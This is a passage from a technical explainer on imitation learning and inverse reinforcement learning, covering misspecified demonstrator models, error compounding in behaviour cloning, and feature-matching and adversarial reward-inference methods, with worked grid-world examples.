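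Chan and colleagues then simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars. The unknown part of the reward was the weight the driver put on keeping up speed, which had four possible values, so there were 2 bits to learn. They varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. They also ran a second method, which estimates a single reward instead of a probability for each candidate, and measured the return, under the true reward, of a trajectory optimised for that estimate. In the table below, a similarity of 1 means that the estimated weights have the right proportions. A return of 1 is optimal, and 0 is the return for driving straight at constant speed.

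| Steps planned ahead | Information gained, in bits | Similarity to true reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when their reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise. This is a bad way to drive, but it separates the rewards into two groups, so it gives about one bit of information about the reward.

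The returns differ much less than the similarities do, and the most accurate reward did not produce the best return. Learning more about the reward therefore did not reliably improve the driving in this environment. The estimates may also be too favorable, because the second method started its search at the true weights to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution.

### When the learner has the wrong model of the mistakes

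All of these gains depend on the learner knowing how the demonstrator errs. When Chan and colleagues replaced the correct model with the standard noisily rational one, inference became much worse, and the damage was far larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior beliefs. For example, a learner that considered 64 rewards equally likely would have a log loss of 6 bits. If it then became confident in a wrong reward and gave the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000, its log loss would rise to about 10 bits.

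On the ice grid, for example, a demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because it never considers the more distant one. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

Random noise in a demonstrator does less harm than short-sightedness, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the reason precise. A learner that models the demonstrator as noisily rational still recovers a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the truly best actions most often. A short-sighted demonstrator breaks this condition, because the action it takes most often may not be the best one. If the learner must also rank all policies correctly, its model can be wrong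 only about the amount of noise. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can tolerate no error in that assumption. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that even when the assumption is true, the learner usually cannot recover the ranking, whereas a learner with a correct noisily rational model always does.

These theorems cover every possible error, including very unlikely ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. When actions are continuous, they can construct a demonstrator that differs from the learner's model by as little as they like and still causes a very large error in the inferred reward. The construction works by placing the deviations exactly on the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen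 by chance. Under a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity, with constant c), they show that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where θ̃ is the inferred reward and KL measures how far the demonstrator's true policy π* is from the assumed policy π̃. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, and the proof assumes that the data single out one reward. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated and real demonstrators, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

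Simulations by Chan and colleagues support the optimistic result. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, and so did a learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another. But they acknowledge that benefiting from the bias still requires a precise model of it. Mistakes about which options the demonstrator had can be especially harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the demonstrator's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot believes were available, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of that reward.

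### Demonstrators of mixed quality

An observer without a model of people's mistakes may still know roughly how well each person performs. On the lava map, suppose one person crosses the lava, another takes the dry detour, and the observer knows that the lava-crosser does worse. If the penalty for lava is p, then 7 − p is less than 6, so p is greater than 1. Knowing this is enough for the observer to choose correctly when the short route is closed.

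Castro and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that looks for a reward that separates each rank of demonstrators from the next by as wide a margin as possible. They tested it on a 16 by 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, a difference that the optimal policy did not show. With four ranks of demonstrators, the learned policy consistently performed at least 20% better than the one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which used only the expert's demonstrations. The test favoured ranking because the lower-ranked demonstrators differed in the respect that the expert's behaviour did not show. But rankings can come from ordinary records, as when Castro and colleagues ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by how much of the day they drove without a passenger.

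*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) combines an optimal expert with weaker ones whose losses have a known upper limit. If somebody crosses the lava and loses at most 3 points compared with the short route, the penalty can be at most 2. In general, the limit on how bad an action can be is tighter when a weaker expert takes that action often and loses little overall. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information. This evidence can show that an action is not very bad, but unlike a ranking, it cannot show that the action is bad. It also requires more data, particularly when the weaker experts choose at random among many actions.

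*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* infers rewards without an optimal expert. Its method takes a declared limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. One experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the inferred reward, the policy that is optimal under the true reward fell short of the best possible return by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy method that pooled the same data, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

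When the twenty demonstrators instead ranged from poor to perfect, the new method's shortfall fell to 0.002. In this experiment, a group of specialists did almost as well as a group that included an expert, but no better. A constant reward would also have a shortfall of zero, so the method looks for a reward that separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. A small language model trained on all five demonstrators preferred the correct answer to a slightly flawed one 75% of the time, compared with 64% when trained on a single demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because it learned to favour the common mistakes. But the feasible-set method needs valid limits on the demonstrators' losses, and if nobody knows these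 limits, the user must tune them by trial and error.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

The demonstrators so far have revealed information by accident, but a teacher can also do so on purpose by departing from the best action. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

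Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Making two staples earns 1.02, while making one of each earns 1.00, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. If the two values sum to 1, making one of each gives the higher total whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92.

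Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a navigation task with 500 random rewards. In their illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. The robot learned a more accurate reward from the instructive demonstrations and lost less return when it acted alone. It lost the least when it expected moderate noise in the demonstrations. It learned nothing if it expected pure noise, and too many rewards predicted the same route for it to distinguish them if it expected perfection. The instructive demonstrations were computed for the robot's particular learning method, an advantage that real teachers may lack.

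People do something similar without computing anything. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked some participants to perform a task and others to show a partner how to do it. In one experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid to a goal, passing coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them 2 points. Those showing the task visited a wider variety of safe tiles and often went back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing it. A standard inference algorithm that did not account for teaching learned the reward better from the showing runs.

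The two groups won about the same number of points. Extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, so the detours that made a run informative did not lower its score. A demonstration can therefore be both perfect and instructive when several routes tie for the best return and the demonstrator picks the one that rules out the most alternative reward functions.

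## How close does copying perfect demonstrations come to the expert?

Behaviour cloning never estimates a reward, so the number of rewards that fit the demonstrations doesn't affect it. It can do worse than the expert only where it copies the expert inexactly. How much worse depends on how often it errs, how much each error reduces the reward, and whether the learner has any way to find out what to do after an error.

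### The algorithm

Behaviour cloning selects the policy with the smallest loss on the n recorded demonstrations. Counting the steps where the policy disagrees with the expert gives the 0–1 loss. The logarithmic loss is

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s),

summed over every recorded step. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 99% pays 0.01 for that step, and one that gives it 1% pays 4.6. Language models use the same loss when they learn to predict the next token.

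When there are few enough states to list, copying the demonstrations produces a lookup table, with arbitrary actions for any state the demonstrations don't include. For those states, a neural network generalises from similar ones, which may or may not give the right action.

### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Once a mistake takes it outside the recorded data, its error rate rises above ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

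Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for the square. Let each step earn between 0 and 1, and assume the worst, that a policy which errs once earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

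Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(H − t + 1) ≤ H²ε.

With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of 0.001, the bound on the expected loss is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 points out of a possible 100. If errors are spread evenly over the episode, the expected loss is only about 4.9 points, because on average half the episode is left when an error occurs. But the error rate is an average over all steps, and the errors may be concentrated at the beginning. A policy that errs on the first step in one run out of ten, and never otherwise, also has an error rate of 0.001. It loses all 100 points in a tenth of its runs, so its expected loss is 10 points, which equals the bound.

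The possible loss is smaller if mistakes are easy to repair and the learner can practise repairing them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure the error rate ε in the states that the learner itself reaches. They prove that the loss is at most uHε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the same horizon and error rate give a bound of 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 points, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

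This improvement requires both conditions. If a wrong action leads over a cliff, u can be as large as 100 and the bound goes back up to 10. If mistakes are repairable but the learner has seen only the states the expert visits, a low error rate on those states does not imply that it can repair its mistakes.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing data from the expert during training. It trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and runs that policy. The expert then labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats. Ross and colleagues used it to steer a kart in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. from images, and it outperformed earlier methods on both. DAgger still uses no reward, but it needs an expert who can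 label new states during training, so a fixed set of demonstrations is not enough.

### How many demonstrations it takes

So far we have taken ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues bound it for n demonstrations in a world with S listable states. A lookup-table policy errs only in states that are missing from the demonstrations. Common states are almost certain to appear there, and very rare ones add little error, so most of the error comes from states that turn up about once in n runs. Adding up the error across states gives a rate of at most about S/n and a loss of at most about SH²/n. With their constant of 4/9, a world with 25 states and a horizon of 20 needs about 4,400 demonstrations to guarantee a loss below one point.

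No algorithm can do better in the worst case. The proof uses a world in which the expert's action moves the agent to a randomly drawn state and any other action sends it to a dead end with no further reward. One state is common and each of the others comes up about once in n draws, so some are always missing from the demonstrations. DAgger, which asks the expert for more labels, has no advantage over cloning here, because a learner that guesses wrong is stuck in the dead end, where the expert's answers are no use. Ross and Bagnell's earlier worst case was weaker because it concerned one particular policy, and a cloned policy solves their example perfectly after a single demonstration.

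A learner that knows the dynamics can do better without querying the expert, because it can calculate where its actions lead. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm copies the expert exactly in every state covered by the first half of the demonstrations. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that its visit frequencies match those in the second half as closely as possible. The loss then grows with H^(3/2) instead of H². *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that this power of H is the best possible with three or more states. It also proves that knowing the expert is optimal can help a learner that knows the dynamics. Without that assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a loss on the order of √H/n with high probability.

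### Why the square can disappear

Foster and colleagues concluded that the square often comes from how researchers set up the learner. Their argument starts from the logarithmic loss. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities between states. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, as Cao and Xie (2026) explain in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Cloning then amounts to estimating one distribution over whole runs, instead of solving H separate prediction problems.

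Standard statistics bounds the error of such an estimate. If the learner chooses among M policies, one of which is the expert's, the distance between the copy's runs and the expert's runs is on the order of log M / n. For a deterministic expert, this distance controls the probability that a run contains any mistake at all. A run with a mistake loses at most R, the largest total reward an episode can give, so the loss is on the order of

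R log M / n.

The horizon H appears only through R and M. With M fixed, if every step can earn 1, R equals H and the loss grows linearly with H. If the only reward is a single point at the end, as when a verifier checks a mathematics answer, R is 1 and the loss does not depend on the answer's length.

This does not contradict the bound of H²ε. When the same policy is used at every time step, a demonstration of 100 steps provides 100 examples for it, so the error rate per step falls in proportion to 1/(nH), and multiplying by H² gives H/n. The lookup tables of Rajaraman and colleagues have a separate entry for each state at each time step, so nothing learned at step 3 helps at step 4. As a result, log M grows with H, and the bound grows with H² again. In the table of rates below, M₁ is the number of policies available at one time step, and constants are omitted.

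| Expert and learner | Each step earns up to 1 | Whole episode earns up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, one policy for all steps | H log M / n | log M / n |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | H² log M₁ / n | H log M₁ / n |
| Expert that varies its actions, one policy for all steps | H √(log M / n) | √(log M / n) |

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a horizon of 100, the calculated loss is about 1.4 points out of 100 for a deterministic expert and a shared policy. For an expert that varies its actions, the loss is about 12 points, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

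Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They cloned trained experts, varying the number of demonstrations and the episode length. For a given number of demonstrations, longer episodes did not increase the shortfall in either environment, which is consistent with the horizon-free bound.

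The slower rate for experts that vary their actions need not apply to perfect experts. Cao and Xie, summarising the result, note that the slower rate is inevitable if the expert may be suboptimal. Such an expert sometimes takes a good action and sometimes a worse one, so a copy that takes the worse one slightly too often loses reward. An optimal expert varies only between equally good actions. If two routes are equally good, a copy that takes the left one 60% of the time instead of the expert's 50% loses nothing. The copy can lose reward only by taking an action that the expert would never take. The argument for deterministic experts therefore still applies, and the loss again shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

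All these bounds compare the copy with the expert, not with the best possible policy. The copy's total shortfall is the expert's shortfall plus the loss from copying. If the expert scores 80 points where 100 are possible, a copy trained on unlimited demonstrations also reaches 80. If the expert is optimal, the copy reaches 100, the same as successful training on the true reward. Under the theorem's assumptions, copying an optimal expert therefore leaves no lasting gap in return, even though the cloned policy contains no estimate of the reward.

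### What noise does to the guarantee

Much of this guarantee disappears when the expert occasionally slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose intended action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step. The learner's goal is to match what the expert would earn without the slips. Even if the learner is given an exact description of the noise, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow like (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps. If the expert slips at one step in twenty on average, that factor is about 170 for 100 steps and about 29,000 for 200. A run of 100 steps has only a 0.6% chance of containing no slips.

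If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about states it reaches on its own, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the horizon. Sriraman and colleagues offer this as a reason why language models often learn more when a teacher model scores the student's own text than when they copy the teacher's. In their tests on modular addition and grade-school mathematics, their version of this method did about as well as copying with a clean teacher and much better with a noisy one. The practical advantage of asking is therefore compatible with the proof that asking a clean expert cannot help in the worst case.

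### Where copying fails even with perfect demonstrations

The theorems also assume that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose. When it is not, for instance because a human driver reacted to something outside the robot's camera image, more demonstrations do not remove the error.

A large set of policies can make the gap to the expert depend on the horizon again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* treats log M as fixed, but *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which studies language models that carry out tasks through a computer's command line, argues that it effectively grows with the length of the demonstrations. Two policies may behave identically for the first ten commands and differ only after fifty, so with longer demonstrations the learner must distinguish more policies using the same number of runs. Training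 on shorter pieces leaves fewer policies to distinguish but doesn't cover the later steps. The paper gives conditions under which an intermediate length is best.

Continuous actions cause a more basic problem. If the expert turns a steering wheel by 3.172 degrees, a learner that turns it by 3.171 degrees has not taken the same action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n observations of a smooth function reduce the average error to about 1/n, but the estimate almost never equals the true value exactly. The 0–1 error rate therefore stays at 1 no matter how much data the learner has, and H²ε gives no useful bound. The guarantee for the logarithmic loss also fails, because it relies on matching a deterministic expert's actions exactly with high probability.

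Small errors in the action can grow into large ones even when the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with problems in which the dynamics are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, and in which a learner can predict the expert's actions accurately on the expert's own states. Any smooth, deterministic policy it learns can still have an error in use that is larger than its error on those states by a factor proportional to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

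The proof pairs two possible systems with two experts. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The systems are like two vehicles whose controls work in opposite directions, so a correction that cancels drift in one amplifies it in the other. The demonstrations do not give the learner enough information to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not reproduce the expert's actions. A learner that tries to copy those actions will, in one of the two systems, apply a correction that makes its own errors grow.

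Knowing the reward better would not solve this problem. The result holds for one fixed cost function, even if the learner knows it in advance, so it also applies to algorithms that train on the recorded data with the true reward attached, and to reward inference when the agent cannot practise in the environment. The learner lacks knowledge of the dynamics, which it could get by acting. In these problems, an agent trained by reinforcement on the true reward could do much better than a cloned one, but entirely because of the practice.

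Changing the form of the policy can also help. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between, so a harmful correction has fewer chances to compound its own errors. Diffusion policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so they can produce more complicated distributions of actions than a policy that adds fixed noise to an average action. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending no control signal led to larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy.

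More varied demonstrations are another remedy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both remedies and finds conditions under which the horizon affects only a secondary part of the error. Varied demonstrations can therefore be more useful than ones that never stray from the ideal path. If the system is unstable when left alone, the error of any policy learned only from the expert's runs grows exponentially in the worst case.

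Engineers often avoid exact matching by sorting continuous actions into bins, which lets them use the same networks as for language. Cao and Xie prove that the logarithmic loss then works again, but rounding the actions adds an error that more data cannot remove. This error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and nearby states lead to similar action probabilities. Without such conditions, it can grow exponentially too.

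These are worst-case results, and many control tasks are easier. Walker2d has continuous actions, yet the cloned walkers that Foster and colleagues trained did not get worse over longer episodes. Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so they don't have to match a real number exactly.

### What an exact copy still lacks

Even a copy that earns exactly as much as the expert can't be used to judge behaviour that the expert never showed. On the five-by-five grid, the robot vacuum cleaner can get from the far corner to its dock by 70 different routes of eight moves. If the water bowl is on the middle tile and no rug interferes, 34 of the routes avoid the bowl and earn 12, and the other 36 go through it and earn 2. If the expert always takes the same good route, the cloned policy learns to give that route a probability close to 1 and the other 69 a probability close to 0. The demonstrations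 don't show which of those 69 are the 33 equally good routes and which are the 36 that go through the bowl.

The choice of policy on the remaining tiles is just as open. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that every policy that repeats a deterministic expert's recorded actions fits the data equally well, whatever it does in unrecorded states. A policy that heads for the bowl from every unfamiliar tile fits as well as one that goes round it. The cloned policy's probabilities measure only how closely a newly proposed route resembles the old one.

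## How do reward-inference methods work, and what do they guarantee?

Most reward-inference methods share one loop and differ in which rewards they allow and how they choose among them.

### The common loop

In each round, the algorithm finds a reward under which the expert scores higher than the learner, then trains the learner on that reward. It stops when no allowed reward gives the expert a lead of more than a small margin.

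Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a game between two players:

min_π max_f [J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)].

Let π_E be the expert's policy, f a candidate reward, and J(π, f) policy π's expected total reward under f. One player picks the candidate reward that maximizes the learner's shortfall, J(π_E, f) − J(π, f), and the other picks the policy π that minimizes this worst-case shortfall. If the true reward is among the candidates, the learner's shortfall under it can't exceed the shortfall under the worst candidate. The algorithm can therefore limit the true shortfall without identifying the true reward.

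The reward also has to account for the learner's earlier policies. If it were based only on the latest one, the learner could keep alternating between the same policies. A robot that lost points for being in the kitchen would move to the hall, then lose points for being in the hall and move back.

### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm works only with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Let w be the list of weights, and let μ(π) be the list of average feature totals that a policy π collects over an episode. The policy's return is w · μ(π). Abbeel and Ng also discount later steps, but the example below does not need to.

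The vacuum cleaner needs three features: moves, visits to the water bowl, and arrivals at the dock. Their true weights are −1, −10 and +20. The expert averages 8 moves, no visits to the bowl and 1 arrival, which gives its usual return of 12. Suppose the untrained robot averages 19 moves, 1 visit to the bowl and 0.1 arrivals. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the weights of the first reward are the expert's averages minus the untrained robot's, which gives −11 for a move, −1 for a visit to the bowl and +0.9 for an arrival at the dock.

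These weights make a move eleven times as bad as the bowl, although under the true reward the bowl is ten times as bad as a move. But every step counts as a move until the robot docks, so the best policy under these weights still takes the shortest route that avoids the bowl. After one round, the robot matches the expert's averages exactly and earns 12.

The guarantee follows from the return being a weighted sum. If the learner's averages are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

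|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ(π_E))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ε,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds for any weights, so the learner needs to know nothing about w except a limit on its length. Suppose the robot averages 8.2 moves, hits the bowl in one run out of a hundred and always docks. The distance is then 0.2 and the true weights have a length of 22.4, so the robot can lose at most about 4.5 points. With the true weights, it actually loses 0.3.

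The guarantee covers only the environment where the demonstrations took place. If somebody moves the bowl so that avoiding it takes ten moves instead of eight, driving through it scores higher under the inferred weights. The robot then earns 2, while an agent with the true reward takes the detour and earns 10.

Abbeel and Ng also prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. With k features, a discount factor γ and a permitted failure probability δ, it suffices to have

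m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. On their grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, this comes to about 400,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence that the error is below 5% of the largest possible return. That is a lot, but the number of cells doesn't appear in the formula, so a much larger grid with the same features would need no more. The lookup tables in the theory of cloning, by contrast, need more demonstrations for every state added.

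The algorithm produces a list of policies, one per round. A person can test them and choose one, or the agent can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out. For example, if the expert cares a lot about noise and the learner has no feature for it, the learner can do much worse than the expert.

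### Choosing among the policies that match

Matching features does not determine a policy, because many policies can have the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over routes that matches the expert's averages and is otherwise as random as possible. In an environment without chance, it has the form

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

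where f lists the route's feature totals, θ the inferred weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With random dynamics, the practical version of the formula is an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

The algorithm fits θ by making the demonstrated routes as probable as possible. The gradient of the average log-probability is

expert's average features − learner's average features,

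which is the same comparison that Abbeel and Ng use. If the expert visits the bowl less often than the current model predicts, the bowl's weight goes down. At the best fit the difference is zero, so the learner has the same guarantee on its return.

If a perfect expert always takes the single best route, the model can match the expert only by giving that route a probability of 1, which requires infinitely large weights. A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, but the size of the inferred reward then depends partly on the penalty. Ziebart and colleagues justify the penalty by the uncertainty in averages from a finite sample.

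Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The same feature weights worked for every destination, whereas a table of copied actions would need separate entries for each.

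### Using a classifier as the reward

Someone has to choose the features, and a poor choice can leave out what the expert cares about. Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward can be any function of the state and action, an agent trained on the inferred reward visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. This amounts to feature matching with a separate feature for each pair, so the agent earns the expert's return under every possible reward.

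Exact matching is impractical with a finite sample, so their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), measures the mismatch with a classifier. Let D(s, a) be the probability the classifier gives that a pair came from the learner. The objective is

min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ · entropy(π).

The learner acts in the environment, the classifier takes one training step on the learner's runs and the expert's, and the learner then takes one step to increase its reward, −log D(s, a). A pair receives a reward of 0.1 if the classifier assigns a 90% probability that it came from the learner, and 2.3 if that probability is 10%. Taking single steps avoids solving a reinforcement learning problem in full before each change of reward. With the best possible classifier, the first two terms measure, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the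 learner's visits and the expert's, which is zero only when the visits match.

Once the agent's behavior matches the expert's, the best classifier gives every state-action pair a probability of one half, so every pair gets the same reward, 0.69. GAIL can therefore train an agent to the expert's level and end with a reward that would be useless for training another agent from scratch.

*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) changes the classifier to obtain a reward worth keeping. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced it with the aim of finding rewards that still work when the dynamics change. Its classifier estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert:

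D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)),

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to capture the reward, while h absorbs potential shaping. When the learner matches the expert, D is again one half, but f must now equal log π_E(a | s) instead of a constant. The estimate therefore still contains information about the expert's choices after training ends.

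More than one pair of g and h satisfies that condition. In an environment without chance, g can be the true reward and h the expert's values V, by the formula for an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1. Setting g to log π_E and h to zero also works. AIRL can exclude this second solution by letting g depend only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if the true reward also depends only on the state, g then recovers it up to a constant. Like similar results, this one requires suitable dynamics and an expert whose choice probabilities, unlike a perfect expert's, reveal how good each action is.

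### What practice changes

Practice lets training detect errors that barely affect the cloning loss. A cloned policy that errs only on the first of 100 steps, in one run out of ten, has a small training loss. But if that error sends it over a cliff, it spends about a tenth of its time at the bottom, where the expert never goes. A classifier that compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visits can easily detect this.

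Swamy generalizes this to every method that fits the game above. If the average mismatch per step is ε, the loss grows at most in proportion to εH. For methods that only use recorded data, the bound grows in proportion to εH² because errors compound. Swamy gives an example in each case where the loss grows that fast.

The two values of ε measure different things, so the comparison favours practice less than it appears to. On the cliff, reducing the mismatch to 0.001 per step means falling in one run in a thousand, which requires an action error rate of 0.00001. Practice helps most when the learner can recover from its mistakes. Swamy shows that the best solution of the game avoids compounding error if some available policy makes only mistakes that the expert could easily repair.

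### Why inference cannot add information

Practice can teach the learner about the environment, but the learner scores its practice runs with a reward it inferred from the demonstrations. The data processing inequality states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. For the true reward θ,

I(θ; inferred reward) ≤ I(θ; demonstrations),

where I is mutual information. In an unfamiliar environment, practice can still reveal the dynamics, which may help in interpreting the demonstrations. A language model already knows its dynamics, since each action just adds a token to the text. It is therefore puzzling that training with a learned reward often works better than training directly on the data.

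*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies preference data, in which a person or a model has chosen the better of two answers. A two-stage method trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. A one-stage method, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the choices directly. The paper first shows when the two methods should be equivalent.

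Suppose the only allowed rewards are log-probabilities of policies, so that each reward has the form r(x) = log π̂(x) for a complete answer x. The second stage then maximises

E_π[log π̂(x)] + entropy(π) = −KL(π ‖ π̂).

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The second stage therefore returns π̂, the policy that the first stage had already fitted implicitly. The proof assumes that both stages find their exact optimum. A similar result holds when training also keeps the policy close to its starting point.

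A second result concerns demonstrations. SPIN, a self-play method for language models, treats the expert's answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In its linear form, the update raises the log-probability of the expert's answers and lowers that of the model's own. The second part averages to zero:

Σ_x π(x) ∇log π(x) = Σ_x ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ_x π(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of a model's possible answers always sum to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. These changes cancel on average, so in the linear form of SPIN the model's own samples add only noise to the gradient. The average gradient is therefore exactly the same as in supervised fine-tuning. This result does not cover versions of SPIN that compare the answers with a nonlinear function.

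The maximum-entropy gradient is also the expert's average minus the learner's, but here the learner's term does not vanish, because features such as visits to the bowl do not average to zero under every policy. Reward inference can differ from cloning when it restricts the reward to a form that some policies' log-probabilities do not have.

### Why a checker can be easier to learn

Swamy and colleagues propose that such a restriction explains the practical advantage. In many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to identify paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. If the reward is simpler, a learner can estimate it from fewer examples and then compute the policy from it.

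The five-by-five grid shows how large the reduction can be. With four actions on each of 25 tiles, there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. If the learner knows that the reward depends only on where the dock and the bowl are, there are 600 possible rewards. If a fixed rule breaks ties, these rewards produce at most 600 policies. The bound for cloning grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, which falls from about 35 to 6.4, so the learner would need less than a fifth as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

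This does not contradict the data processing inequality. The extra knowledge comes from assuming that the reward is simple, and a wrong assumption would mislead the learner. A cloned policy could benefit in the same way if training were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent under some assumptions, but they know of no convenient way to impose the restriction except by learning a reward and then training a policy on it.

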